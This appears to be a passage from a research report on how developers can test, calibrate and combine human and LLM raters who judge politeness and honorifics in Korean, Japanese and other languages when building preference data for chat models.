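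The model did better on verbs that depend on whose side the speaker is on, such as *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give". It preferred the suitable reply in 82% of situations of one kind and 77% of the other. J-PragEval has 56 items on each feature, all written by Braun, and tests one small model, so it is more useful as a design than as evidence about the large models that developers use as judges.

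Even a judge with perfect knowledge of Japanese needs to know who will read the message. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) presents a system that marks each relevant fact about a situation as observed, inferred or unknown. If an unknown fact could change the reply, the system asks the user one question before a language model writes it. Nine native Chinese speakers ranked its replies first in 51% of cases, significantly ahead of two simpler methods. Three native Japanese speakers showed no significant preference.

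The Chinese and Japanese groups favoured the same method in five of ten matched scenarios. With three Japanese raters, that could easily be chance. Still, a developer can't assume a label from Chinese raters applies to the Japanese version of a pair. The questions themselves may be more useful for labelling, since a judge that detects a missing fact could flag the prompt instead of guessing.

### Whom do models honour?

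A judge may also learn its norms from text that treats people unequally. Hindi and Bengali writers must choose between honorific and plain forms when they write about someone. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in the honorific form and *vaha chikitsak hai* in the plain form. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language and found honorifics in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

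Hindi articles used honorifics for about 82% of men but only 68% of women. The gap was much smaller in Bengali, where the figures were 88% for men and 85% for women. Malala Yousafzai, for example, received honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi. Articles in both languages were also less likely to use honorifics for children, people with bad reputations and people from other cultures.

Mukherjee and colleagues then had each of six models, including GPT-4o and the Indian model Krutrim-2, write about people with similar characteristics, both directly in Hindi or Bengali and by writing in English and translating the result. The models' use of honorifics didn't fully match Wikipedia's. GPT-4o generally used honorifics for gods and elders, but it made weaker distinctions by fame, age and gender when it wrote directly without a name. In one translation task it used honorifics only 56.1% of the time,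 well below Wikipedia's rate in either language.

The experiment tested what models write, so it doesn't show which sentence they would prefer as judges. It also covers people a text mentions, not the person it addresses. But developers could adapt it by showing a model judge the two Hindi sentences about a doctor, changing only the doctor's gender, and seeing whether the judge's preference changes.

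Native speakers are an imperfect standard here too. Mukherjee and colleagues asked some of them which forms they would use for people in an encyclopedia article, and the speakers chose different forms for the same person.

### Hints and indirect requests

Researchers have tested implicature more thoroughly than honorifics, but mostly on models that are now old. For *MultiPragEval*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 300 multiple-choice questions in Korean and translated them into English, German and Chinese. In one, Yeong-hee asks why there are so many mandarins in Cheol-su's kitchen, and he says his uncle lives on Jeju, an island known for them. The correct choice is that the uncle sent the fruit.

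Of 15 models, Claude 3 Opus scored highest in Korean at 87.1%, slightly above its English score of 85.0%. GPT-4 scored 81.3% in Korean and GPT-3.5 scored 38.9%, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. Even in early 2024, the best model could work out many Korean hints. But answering the mandarin question correctly requires knowing where mandarins grow and why the uncle is relevant, not whether Cheol-su chose a suitable verb ending.

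*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models from the same period with 52 Koreans aged 20 to 30. The study put the same sentence in two contexts. For example, "It's nice outside" is first an answer to a question about the weather. In the second context, a wife says it to a husband who has spent the day on the sofa, to suggest going out.

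| | Direct meaning | Indirect meaning | Indirect requests and suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean participants | 75.2% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% | 38.3% |

GPT-4 interpreted plain statements more accurately than people did but often missed requests phrased as statements. A judge with this weakness might penalize a tactful Japanese refusal as an incomplete answer. Claude 3 Opus came much closer to the human pattern.

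The human scores also raise doubts about the answer key. In one item, a restaurant employee tells waiting customers "It's sold out", and the key classifies this as a suggestion to go elsewhere. All 52 Koreans and all 12 models chose "providing information" instead. The key is probably wrong on this item, since no native speaker chose its answer.

These results are old, and current models may do far better. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), a newer test in English, reports that models identified a speaker's main emotion from indirect remarks only 25% of the time, compared with 54% for people. But three trained annotators agreed unanimously on just 14% of the scenarios, so a low score may partly reflect arbitrary reference answers. Identifying the emotion behind a sarcastic English remark is also a rather different task from judging the register of a Korean email.

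### Weighing register against content

None of these tests makes a judge choose between a reply that suits its reader and one that contains more information. Raters of preference pairs face that choice all the time. A judge could recognise every speech level, know that *hae* is wrong for a bank, and still prefer the *hae* draft because it mentions the opening hours.

Results on other qualities suggest that LLM judges disagree with each other most on the criteria that are hardest to see in the text. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed fairly well on whether a response refused a request but only weakly on cultural sensitivity. On MENLO, an LLM judge's ratings showed more than twice as much improvement in a tuned model as people's ratings did.

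LLM judges tend to give longer responses higher scores, which makes it harder to test whether they can assess politeness. Polite endings are often longer, so a judge could appear to reward politeness when it is only rewarding length, as a reward model can.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows that such a bias can survive the usual checks. Kishore simulated scores for 120 requests by learners of English and gave only the LLM judges a preference for longer requests. The judges' combined scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the simulated human raters and met the standard benchmarks for agreement. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between the judges' and humans' scores with the length of each request.

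### How far does consistency help?

The best argument for models, besides cost, is that they apply the same instructions to every pair. Youn's three Korean raters differed in severity and ranked the same learners differently, and human raters also get tired. A developer can rerun a model judge and expect much the same answers.

A language model judge's scores can be consistent across repeated runs and still depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. In Kishore's simulation, repeated scores from the same model and prompt had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. Kishore then calculated how well a single score would hold up under a different model or an equally good prompt, and got 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the same judge five times raised this only to 0.78, whereas four scores from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Repeating one judge can't show what another would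 have chosen, though the data were artificial and the figures for real judges may differ.

Language models also cover many languages less completely than they appear to. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study of five judges in 25 languages that found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Agreement was even lower in languages with little training data, where developers have the most trouble finding raters. The survey of 33 papers adds that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem in that study.

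*When Languages Disagree* (2026) trained judges to give the same verdict on versions of an item that have the same meaning in different languages, and their accuracy rose. This training makes sense when a response contains a wrong sum or a faulty argument, but it could do harm when the responses differ only in register. The two drafts to the bank have the same English translation, so a judge trained to give matching verdicts in English and Korean might learn to call them a tie.

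### Errors that judges share

Adding raters helps when their mistakes are unrelated. A single judge that labels a whole dataset makes the same mistake wherever the same situation comes up, so collecting more labels from it repeats the error.

A judge can also amplify the errors of the people who trained it. In the earlier example, in which 60% of raters overlooked verb endings and chose the shorter draft, the casual message to the bank got 62% of the votes. A judge that learned those votes perfectly would give the casual draft a 62% chance of winning. If the developer records only the judge's preferred response, the casual draft wins every time, and the new data omit the 38% of votes for the formal draft, which came from the raters who understood the situation.

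Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. LoCar's *hapsyo* test included HCX-DASH-002, Kanana and Claude 3 Haiku, which come from three different companies, two of them Korean. If each model accepted every response, a majority vote among them would also have scored 39%. Models that learn from overlapping text or preference data may well share such weaknesses, and their agreement would then look like evidence that they are right.

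Relying on one model family increases the risk. Of the 33 papers in the survey, 26 used GPT models as judges, and 15 used judges from only one family. Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4o to label honorifics in text that GPT-4o had written, so if it habitually misread a form, the error could have distorted both its labels and the comparison with Wikipedia.

### A division of labour

Someone must set the required level for the ending check, and a native speaker can do that. For the message to the bank, a rater could read the prompt and decide that *hapsyo* and *haeyo* are acceptable but *hae* is not. A program could then apply that one decision to the endings in every response, even if a chat model wrote 64 drafts.

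LLM judges are better suited to comparing accuracy and completeness, since much of what reward models learn about these from English carries over to other languages. They could also flag prompts that don't say who will read the message, although researchers would need to test how reliably. The developer could then add the missing information before anyone labels the pair.

Native raters should continue to judge cases that depend on a humble verb, a particle or an unfinished refusal. A check that looks only at endings misses these, and the evidence that models judge them well is old or comes from narrow tests. Raters should also make the choice when one reply is suitable and another is more informative, because developers have no human standard for that choice until raters provide one.

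Native raters should also label some pairs on which the models agree. The survey recommends human checks on at least a small part of the data in low-resource languages, and a random sample would serve better than a selection of disputed pairs. If the three models that scored 39% on the *hapsyo* test accepted every item, they never disagreed, so a developer who sent only disagreements to a Korean rater would have found none of their 33 mistakes.

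## How can raters be tested, calibrated and combined?

Before testing raters, a developer has to decide which register counts as right. The developer can then check whether candidates recognise it, adjust for differences in how they score, and combine their labels. Language testers have methods for all of this because they have long graded learners' politeness. Nobody appears to have published a trial of these methods on raters of preference pairs, so their value for that purpose is inferred.

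### Choosing the target register

A test of raters needs an answer key, and the right answers depend on who is speaking to whom. Hudson, Detmer and Brown (1992), in *A framework for testing cross-cultural pragmatics*, describe situations by three variables: the relative power of speaker and hearer, the social distance between them, and the degree of imposition (how much the speaker asks of the hearer, or how serious the offence is). They designed the framework to compare Japanese and American speakers.

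Youn used Korean versions of their situations. In one, someone in a department meeting wants to borrow a pen from the head of department. The head has more power but is a familiar colleague, and the request is small. In another, a shop assistant has to tell a valued customer that an antique watch is not ready as promised. The customer is more distant and the broken promise is serious, so polite verb endings alone won't be enough.

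Prompts for chat models seldom supply all this information. A developer could add a line to each prompt stating who the writer and reader are, how well they know each other and what is at stake. For Korean, the line should also give their ages. For Japanese, it should say whether they belong to the same company, because that determines whose actions take humble verbs. This takes extra writing, but the same description can be used for both responses and by every rater.

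The target speech level is harder to choose for a chat model's own replies. Jeong and colleagues could choose levels at random for their tests of car assistants, but a developer has to pick one that suits users. If a user writes in the casual *hae* level, one Korean speaker may want a friendly reply in the same style, while another may expect the assistant to stay polite, as a shop clerk would with a customer who speaks casually. A developer could ask users which they prefer and write the answer into the raters' guidelines. Where speakers reasonably differ, the answer key for testing raters should accept more than one level.

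### Discourse completion tasks

A discourse completion task describes a situation and asks test takers what they would say. Hudson, Detmer and Brown (1995), in *Developing prototypic measures of cross-cultural pragmatics*, built six tests around such situations. According to Youn, these are a written task with free answers, a multiple-choice version, a spoken version, a role play and two self-assessments. Native speakers score each answer on six criteria, from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 5 (completely appropriate). The table applies the criteria to the shop assistant's message about the watch, using invented faults.

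| Criterion | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Speech act | The assistant reports the delay but never apologises |
| Expressions | The apology is a word-for-word translation from English |
| Amount of information | The customer doesn't learn when the watch will be ready |
| Formality | The message is in *hae* |
| Directness | It opens with "Come back tomorrow" |
| Politeness | The verb endings are polite, but the assistant blames the customer for coming early |

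Formality and politeness are separate criteria, so a message can pass one and fail the other. Youn's scoring sheet prints a minus and a plus sign beside the last four criteria, apparently so that raters can mark whether an answer has too little or too much of that quality. Without those signs, a 2 for formality would not show whether the answer was too casual, such as *hae* to a bank, or too formal, such as *hapsyo* to an old friend.

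A developer could test candidates by asking them to write answers or to score prepared ones. Written answers take a long time to mark, and the marker needs the same competence that the test is meant to measure. Youn's learners took about half an hour over each set of 18 situations, and the three raters needed about two weeks to score everything. Having candidates score prepared answers takes less time and is closer to the work of rating preference pairs.

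Of the six tests, the multiple-choice one most closely resembles preference pairs, but the evidence for it is mixed. Yamashita gave Japanese versions of all six to 47 American learners of Japanese in 1996, and Youn reports that all except the multiple-choice test were reasonably reliable and valid. Ahn tested 53 learners of Korean in 2005 and got reasonable results from five of the tests, including multiple choice. Both studies tested learners, so the questions may be too easy to distinguish good native raters from careless ones.

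A good test also needs to cover different situations. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain point out that combining requests, refusals and apologies with different levels of power, distance and imposition produces a wide range of challenges. If power, distance and imposition each have two levels, there are 24 combinations, and a test that contained only requests to superiors would cover at most four of them.

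### Two sample items

A minimal pair is two responses that differ in only one feature, here register. Because the content is the same, a rater can't choose between them by accuracy or detail. The following item, written for this purpose, adapts Youn's pen situation. The user asks for a one-line request to make to the person in the next seat.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | *Pen jom billil su isseulkkayo?* | *Pen jom billil su isseulkka?* |
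| English | Could I borrow a pen? | Could I borrow a pen? |
| If the hearer is the head of department | Right | Wrong |
| If the hearer is a close friend of the same age | Wrong | Right |

Each candidate should see the item twice, once with each hearer, with other items in between. The developer should give credit only when both answers are right, because someone who always picks the politer draft will get one version right and the other wrong.

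Ten such items would separate these groups well. With a pass mark of eight, a competent rater who is right 95% of the time on each version would pass about 93% of the time, if errors are independent. Someone guessing at random would pass about once in 2,400 attempts, and someone who always chose the politer draft would score zero.

However, these items don't catch raters who notice register but rank it below everything else. Some items therefore need to make raters choose between better register and better content. In this Japanese example, the user asks for a message telling a client that Tanaka, the president of the user's company, will visit at two o'clock tomorrow.

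| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | *Ashita, shachō no Tanaka ga ukagaimasu.* | *Ashita no gogo niji ni, shachō no Tanaka ga irasshaimasu.* |
| English | Our president, Tanaka, will visit you tomorrow. | Our president, Tanaka, will visit you at 2 p.m. tomorrow. |

The candidate answers three questions: which draft uses honorifics more suitably, which word decided that choice, and which draft is better overall. The answer to the first is A, because it uses *ukagaimasu*, a humble verb for visiting, while the other draft uses *irasshaimasu*, which honours the writer's own president in front of a client. The second question identifies candidates who chose A for another reason, such as its length.

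The last question has no right answer, since the client does need to know the time, but the responses show how much weight a candidate gives to honorifics. If a candidate always identifies the right verb but also always prefers the draft with more information, a reward model trained on that person's overall choices will learn little about register.

Developers should try the items on several native speakers before using them. Such a trial would have exposed the question in the Korean test of indirect speech on which all 52 Koreans rejected the official answer. The items also have to stay secret, because raters on a crowdsourcing site could share them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) follows the practice of secure testing programmes, which publish a test's design and the evidence for it but withhold live questions and answer keys. Developers would need to keep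 writing new items.

### Should the test be open to everyone?

A developer who can test raters directly has less reason to accept only native speakers. Some people who learned Korean as adults have spent years writing to Korean clients, which some native speakers have never done. If the test is open to both groups, the developer can select raters by what they know.

Language background affects how untrained raters score. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained people scored 112 recordings of spoken English from the TOEFL exam. About 20% of the variation in their scores was tied to their backgrounds and attitudes, and the strongest predictor was whether they were native speakers. Short online training greatly reduced these influences in a subsample of especially harsh and lenient raters.

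That finding somewhat supports admitting bilingual raters after training, but the study measured scores for spoken English, not choices about politeness. A short test also covers only a few of the thousands of situations that someone who grew up in Korea has met, so a bilingual candidate might pass and still misread a hint or a regional expression that the test left out. The developer could start by giving everyone a longer test, then check whether the native and second-language raters who pass label new minimal pairs equally well.

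Developers may not expect to spend money on testing raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) contrasts large testing companies, which employ many highly trained career raters, with AI projects, which often hire temporary raters through crowdsourcing sites or data companies. In a small, less well-trained pool, a few unusual raters can noticeably change the results.

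### Measuring severity

Raters who pass the same test can still differ in severity. Testers measure this with many-facet Rasch measurement, a statistical model published by Michael Linacre in 1989:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

P_k is the probability that a rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. Ability is the learner's ability in a language exam, and would be the quality of the response when rating chat models. Item difficulty is how hard it is to do well on a given task or criterion, and step difficulty is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. The model estimates ability, rater severity, item difficulty and step difficulty from the scores and places them on a common scale, in units called logits.

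If the right-hand side is zero for a rater of average severity, that rater is as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a rater one logit harsher, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall to 0.37, which means a 27% chance of a 4 when the rater gives one of those two scores.

Youn's harshest and most lenient raters were 0.51 logits apart, so the most lenient rater had about 1.7 times the harshest rater's odds of giving the higher of any two neighbouring scores. Scores run up to 30, and this difference applies at every step, so it adds up to several points. The table shows the effect on the written answers, whose overall mean was 22.65.

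| Rater | Mean score | Difference from overall mean | A score of 23 after subtracting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.91 | +4.3 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 22.09 | −0.6 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 18.95 | −3.7 | 26.7 |

A score of 23 is poor from Rater 1 but good from Rater 3. Correcting for this by simple subtraction fails near the ends of the scale, where a 28 from Rater 3 would become 31.7, above the maximum of 30. The Rasch model avoids this problem because it doesn't require points to be equally spaced. On Youn's scale, the distance from 28 to 30 is larger than that from 24 to 26.

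The model can only separate severity from quality if raters' work overlaps. If one person scores every email to a boss and another scores every message to a friend, low scores for the emails could mean a harsh rater or bad emails. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting three to five ratings per response and sharing responses across all raters. A developer could have everyone label a common set of pairs, though they would then label fewer new ones.

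Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. T5 had the highest raw average among the summarising models. After adjustment, two models tuned on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The new ranking is uncertain, though, because the researchers fitted the Rasch model separately for each summariser, and scores from separate fits may not share a scale.

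### What calibration doesn't correct

Adjusting for severity doesn't change the result of a direct comparison, because a rater's severity shifts both scores equally. Suppose the formal draft to the bank deserves 24 points and the casual one 18. Rater 1's leniency would raise these to 28.3 and 22.3, and Rater 3's harshness would lower them to 20.3 and 14.3. Both raters would still prefer the formal draft by six points.

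Suppose a rater of average severity gives casual drafts eight extra points for friendliness. The rater would score the drafts 24 and 26 and choose the wrong one. If the same rater also took points off formal drafts elsewhere, their average could look normal, and a severity adjustment would change nothing. A rater who is indifferent to register would give both drafts the same score, and no adjustment can supply the missing judgement about register.

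The Rasch model can still help a developer find raters' wrong norms if the developer looks for patterns in the scores it fails to predict. Youn checked each rater's scores on every task this way. For a customer's request to look at something in a display case, Rater 1 gave 1.1 points more than the model predicted and Rater 3 gave 2.2 fewer. To find raters who always reward formality, a developer would record each response's speech level and check whether any rater scores *hapsyo* higher than predicted even in messages to friends.

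Standard versions of the model can miss such patterns. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that these versions usually assume a rater is equally severe with every person or text, whatever the order of the work. Severity can drift over time. Mixing a few familiar test pairs into each week's work would show whether a rater's choices had changed, though raters might learn to recognise the pairs.

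The rules for flagging bad raters also need care. Youn called a rater inconsistent only if a measure of erratic scoring was more than two standard deviations from the group's average. With three raters, no one can be that far from the average, so the rule could not have flagged anyone. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% on each measure, but this would flag people even in a group where everyone is competent. Raters can instead be judged on their answers to minimal pairs, a standard that doesn't depend on the rest of the group.

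High agreement can't replace these checks. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from NCIEA, an American organisation that advises on school tests, argues that agreement statistics can't show the amount or kind of inaccuracy. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) give an example in *Rating the Raters*, where nine language models rated how hateful several thousand social media comments were by answering ten questions about each.

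The nine models' combined scores ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scores did. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Yet the steps between the answer options were out of order, so a higher option didn't reliably mean a more violent comment. A five-point politeness scale could fail in the same way even if every rater agreed. Developers who use LLM judges can run the same analysis on them, treating each judge as another rater.

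### What training changes

Training more often makes individual raters more consistent than it makes different raters equally severe. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, followed 16 raters of English placement essays at the University of California, Los Angeles, half of them inexperienced. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent. Afterwards, the two groups were closer and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

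Eckes cites several other studies in which raters still differed in severity after training, and one in which the differences persisted over three years. In 2002, Kondo-Brown found that trained raters of learners' Japanese writing were individually consistent but differed significantly in severity. Youn describes a 2007 study in which an online training programme for raters of English writing had minimal effect on their consistency or bias.

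For preference pairs, consistency is the more useful gain. But none of these studies tested whether training corrects a wrong idea about politeness. A rater who thinks *itadaku* honours a client could probably learn the correct rule in a few minutes. It may be harder to make a rater care about speech levels, and one who doesn't might pay attention to them only during the test. Training could also spread a wrong rule to the whole group.

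A developer could cheaply test whether explained examples improve raters' choices. Half of the new raters would study ten such examples in Korean or Japanese before starting work, and the other half would start without them. The developer would then compare the two groups on hidden minimal pairs, and compare them again a month later to see whether any improvement lasted.

### Whose norm?

Calibration can also impose one group's way of speaking on others. If the answer key comes from official guidelines or from office workers in the capital, the test may reject people from other regions, younger speakers and service workers. Their preferences would never reach the reward model. *Assessment of Cross-cultural Pragmatics*, a project description from NFLRC, a language centre at the University of Hawai'i, names variability as one of the main difficulties in building tests of pragmatic competence.

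The case for a standard is strongest when the user has to satisfy a particular reader. Someone who asks for a letter to a bank wants to avoid offending the bank, regardless of how the rater speaks at home. Japanese readers in the experiment by Orita and colleagues marked learners down for their wording. That may be unfair, but a learner who asks a chat model to write an email presumably wants to avoid the penalty.

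Requiring standard language is harder to justify when nobody outside the conversation will judge it. A user from Busan who asks for a text to a cousin may want it in Busan dialect. If all the raters learned to prefer standard Korean, the chat model would keep replacing dialect with standard Korean even where dialect was appropriate.

The developer can limit this risk by scoring only items that speakers of different ages and regions agree on. For example, an item about using a humble verb for a client's eating would count toward the score, while the choice between *hapsyo* and *haeyo* for a new colleague would stay in the questionnaire unscored. The people who write and check the key also need varied backgrounds, or they may mistake their own habits for general agreement. Recruiting such a panel adds cost and delay, especially for languages with few available raters.

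### Labels and reasons

Once work begins, raters can label register separately from their overall choice. For each pair, they would say which response suits its reader better, or answer that both are suitable, neither is, or the prompt doesn't give enough information to tell. If a rater of the bank drafts prefers the casual one because it includes the opening hours, an ordinary label records only that preference. A register label would also record that the formal draft addressed the bank correctly.

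A developer could train one reward model on overall preferences and another on the register labels, then decide how to weight them. This would reduce the confusion between politeness and length, because a long casual response could win overall while losing on register. Some confusion would remain, since some raters might take length as a sign of courtesy.

Separate labels take more time and may produce less agreement. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of learners' essays, cites research in which raters found it easier to give one overall score than to score separate aspects, and agreed more on the overall score. Li and colleagues found that some categories on their six-point scale for Chinese were redundant. A few clearly different options may therefore work better than a long scale.

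The guidelines must also explain what "suits its reader" means. Feng found that Chinese raters commented more on appropriateness when they judged speech acts such as requests, but more on whether the message achieved its purpose when they judged set phrases. Without a definition, two raters could give the same register label for different reasons. Asking about register before the overall choice might make raters give it more weight in that choice, so a developer should try both orders on a sample.

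Raters should give their reasons in the language they are judging. A Korean rater can then quote the verb ending and name the relationship it implies. In *Rater Behaviour When Judging Language Learners' Pragmatic Appropriateness in Extended Discourse*, Sydorenko, Maynard and Guntly had three judges mark the appropriate and inappropriate parts of each request and explain their scores. Raters of preference pairs could likewise highlight the word they based their choice on, which takes a few seconds.

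The developer then needs someone who can read the raters' reasons in the original language. A translation is enough to sort the reasons by topic, but not to check a claim about an honorific verb. To keep costs down, the developer could ask for full reasons only on a random tenth of the pairs and on any pair where raters disagree about register.

### Weighting votes by test results

Test results can also determine how much each rater's vote counts. If raters err independently and a rater is right with probability p, the best weight for that rater's vote is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20, and one who guesses gets zero.

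Suppose two raters with 95% accuracy choose the formal draft of a message to a bank, and three with 55% accuracy choose the casual one. A simple majority picks the casual draft. If each vote is weighted by the natural log of the rater's odds of being correct, the formal draft wins by 5.89 to 0.60.

Weights from a short test are imprecise. A rater who gets 18 of 20 questions right could have a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%, which corresponds to a weight between 0.85 and 3.5. Two or three broad bands are safer than exact weights. The developer should also use these weights only for the register label, because a rater who knows honorifics well may be a poor judge of a tax calculation.

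Raters who make the same mistakes should get less combined weight than the formula gives them. The formula also gives a negative weight to anyone who is wrong more than half the time, so their vote for one draft counts as a vote for the other. Retraining such a rater or leaving out their votes is better, because they may not be wrong that often on every kind of message.

A Rasch model can combine ratings given on a scale. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates AI answers to questions about animal health, used one to combine annotators' scores for how harmful each claim could be. The model estimated how readily each annotator moved from one score to the next and accounted for this in the claim's final score. The same approach could combine ratings of how well a response suits its reader, but raters indifferent to register would still add only noise.

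### Keeping and reporting disagreement

Weighting raters' answers assumes that one answer is right. When disagreement follows age or region, the developer should keep each group's answers separate. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* does this for judgements of racism in texts. It groups annotators by how they respond, then gives each text a separate score for each group.

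Applied to Korean, such a model might separate raters who prefer *hapsyo* for a new colleague from those who prefer *haeyo*. The developer could then check whether the groups differ in age, region or occupation. If they do, the developer can label each response with the readers it suits, and a chat model could use that information when a user describes the reader. But the members of a group might also share an error. Their answers to the undisputed test items would help the developer distinguish a shared error from a real difference in preference.

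Detecting such differences requires many raters as well as many labels. The Korean part of NVIDIA's dataset has about 840 pairs, so three labels per pair would give about 2,520 labels. If these were independent and split evenly between younger and older raters, they would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in how often the two groups chose *haeyo*. But if only five people in each group did all the labeling, one or two unusual raters could produce the same gap.

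Other researchers can check for these patterns only if the dataset identifies each rater by a code and includes the labels from before any filtering. It should also give each rater's age range, first languages, region of upbringing, current country, experience using the language at work, and test result. In a small group, these details could identify a rater. A record of a woman in her sixties who grew up on Jeju and lives in Norway might fit only one person, so the developer may have to publish broader categories and let researchers apply for the exact details.
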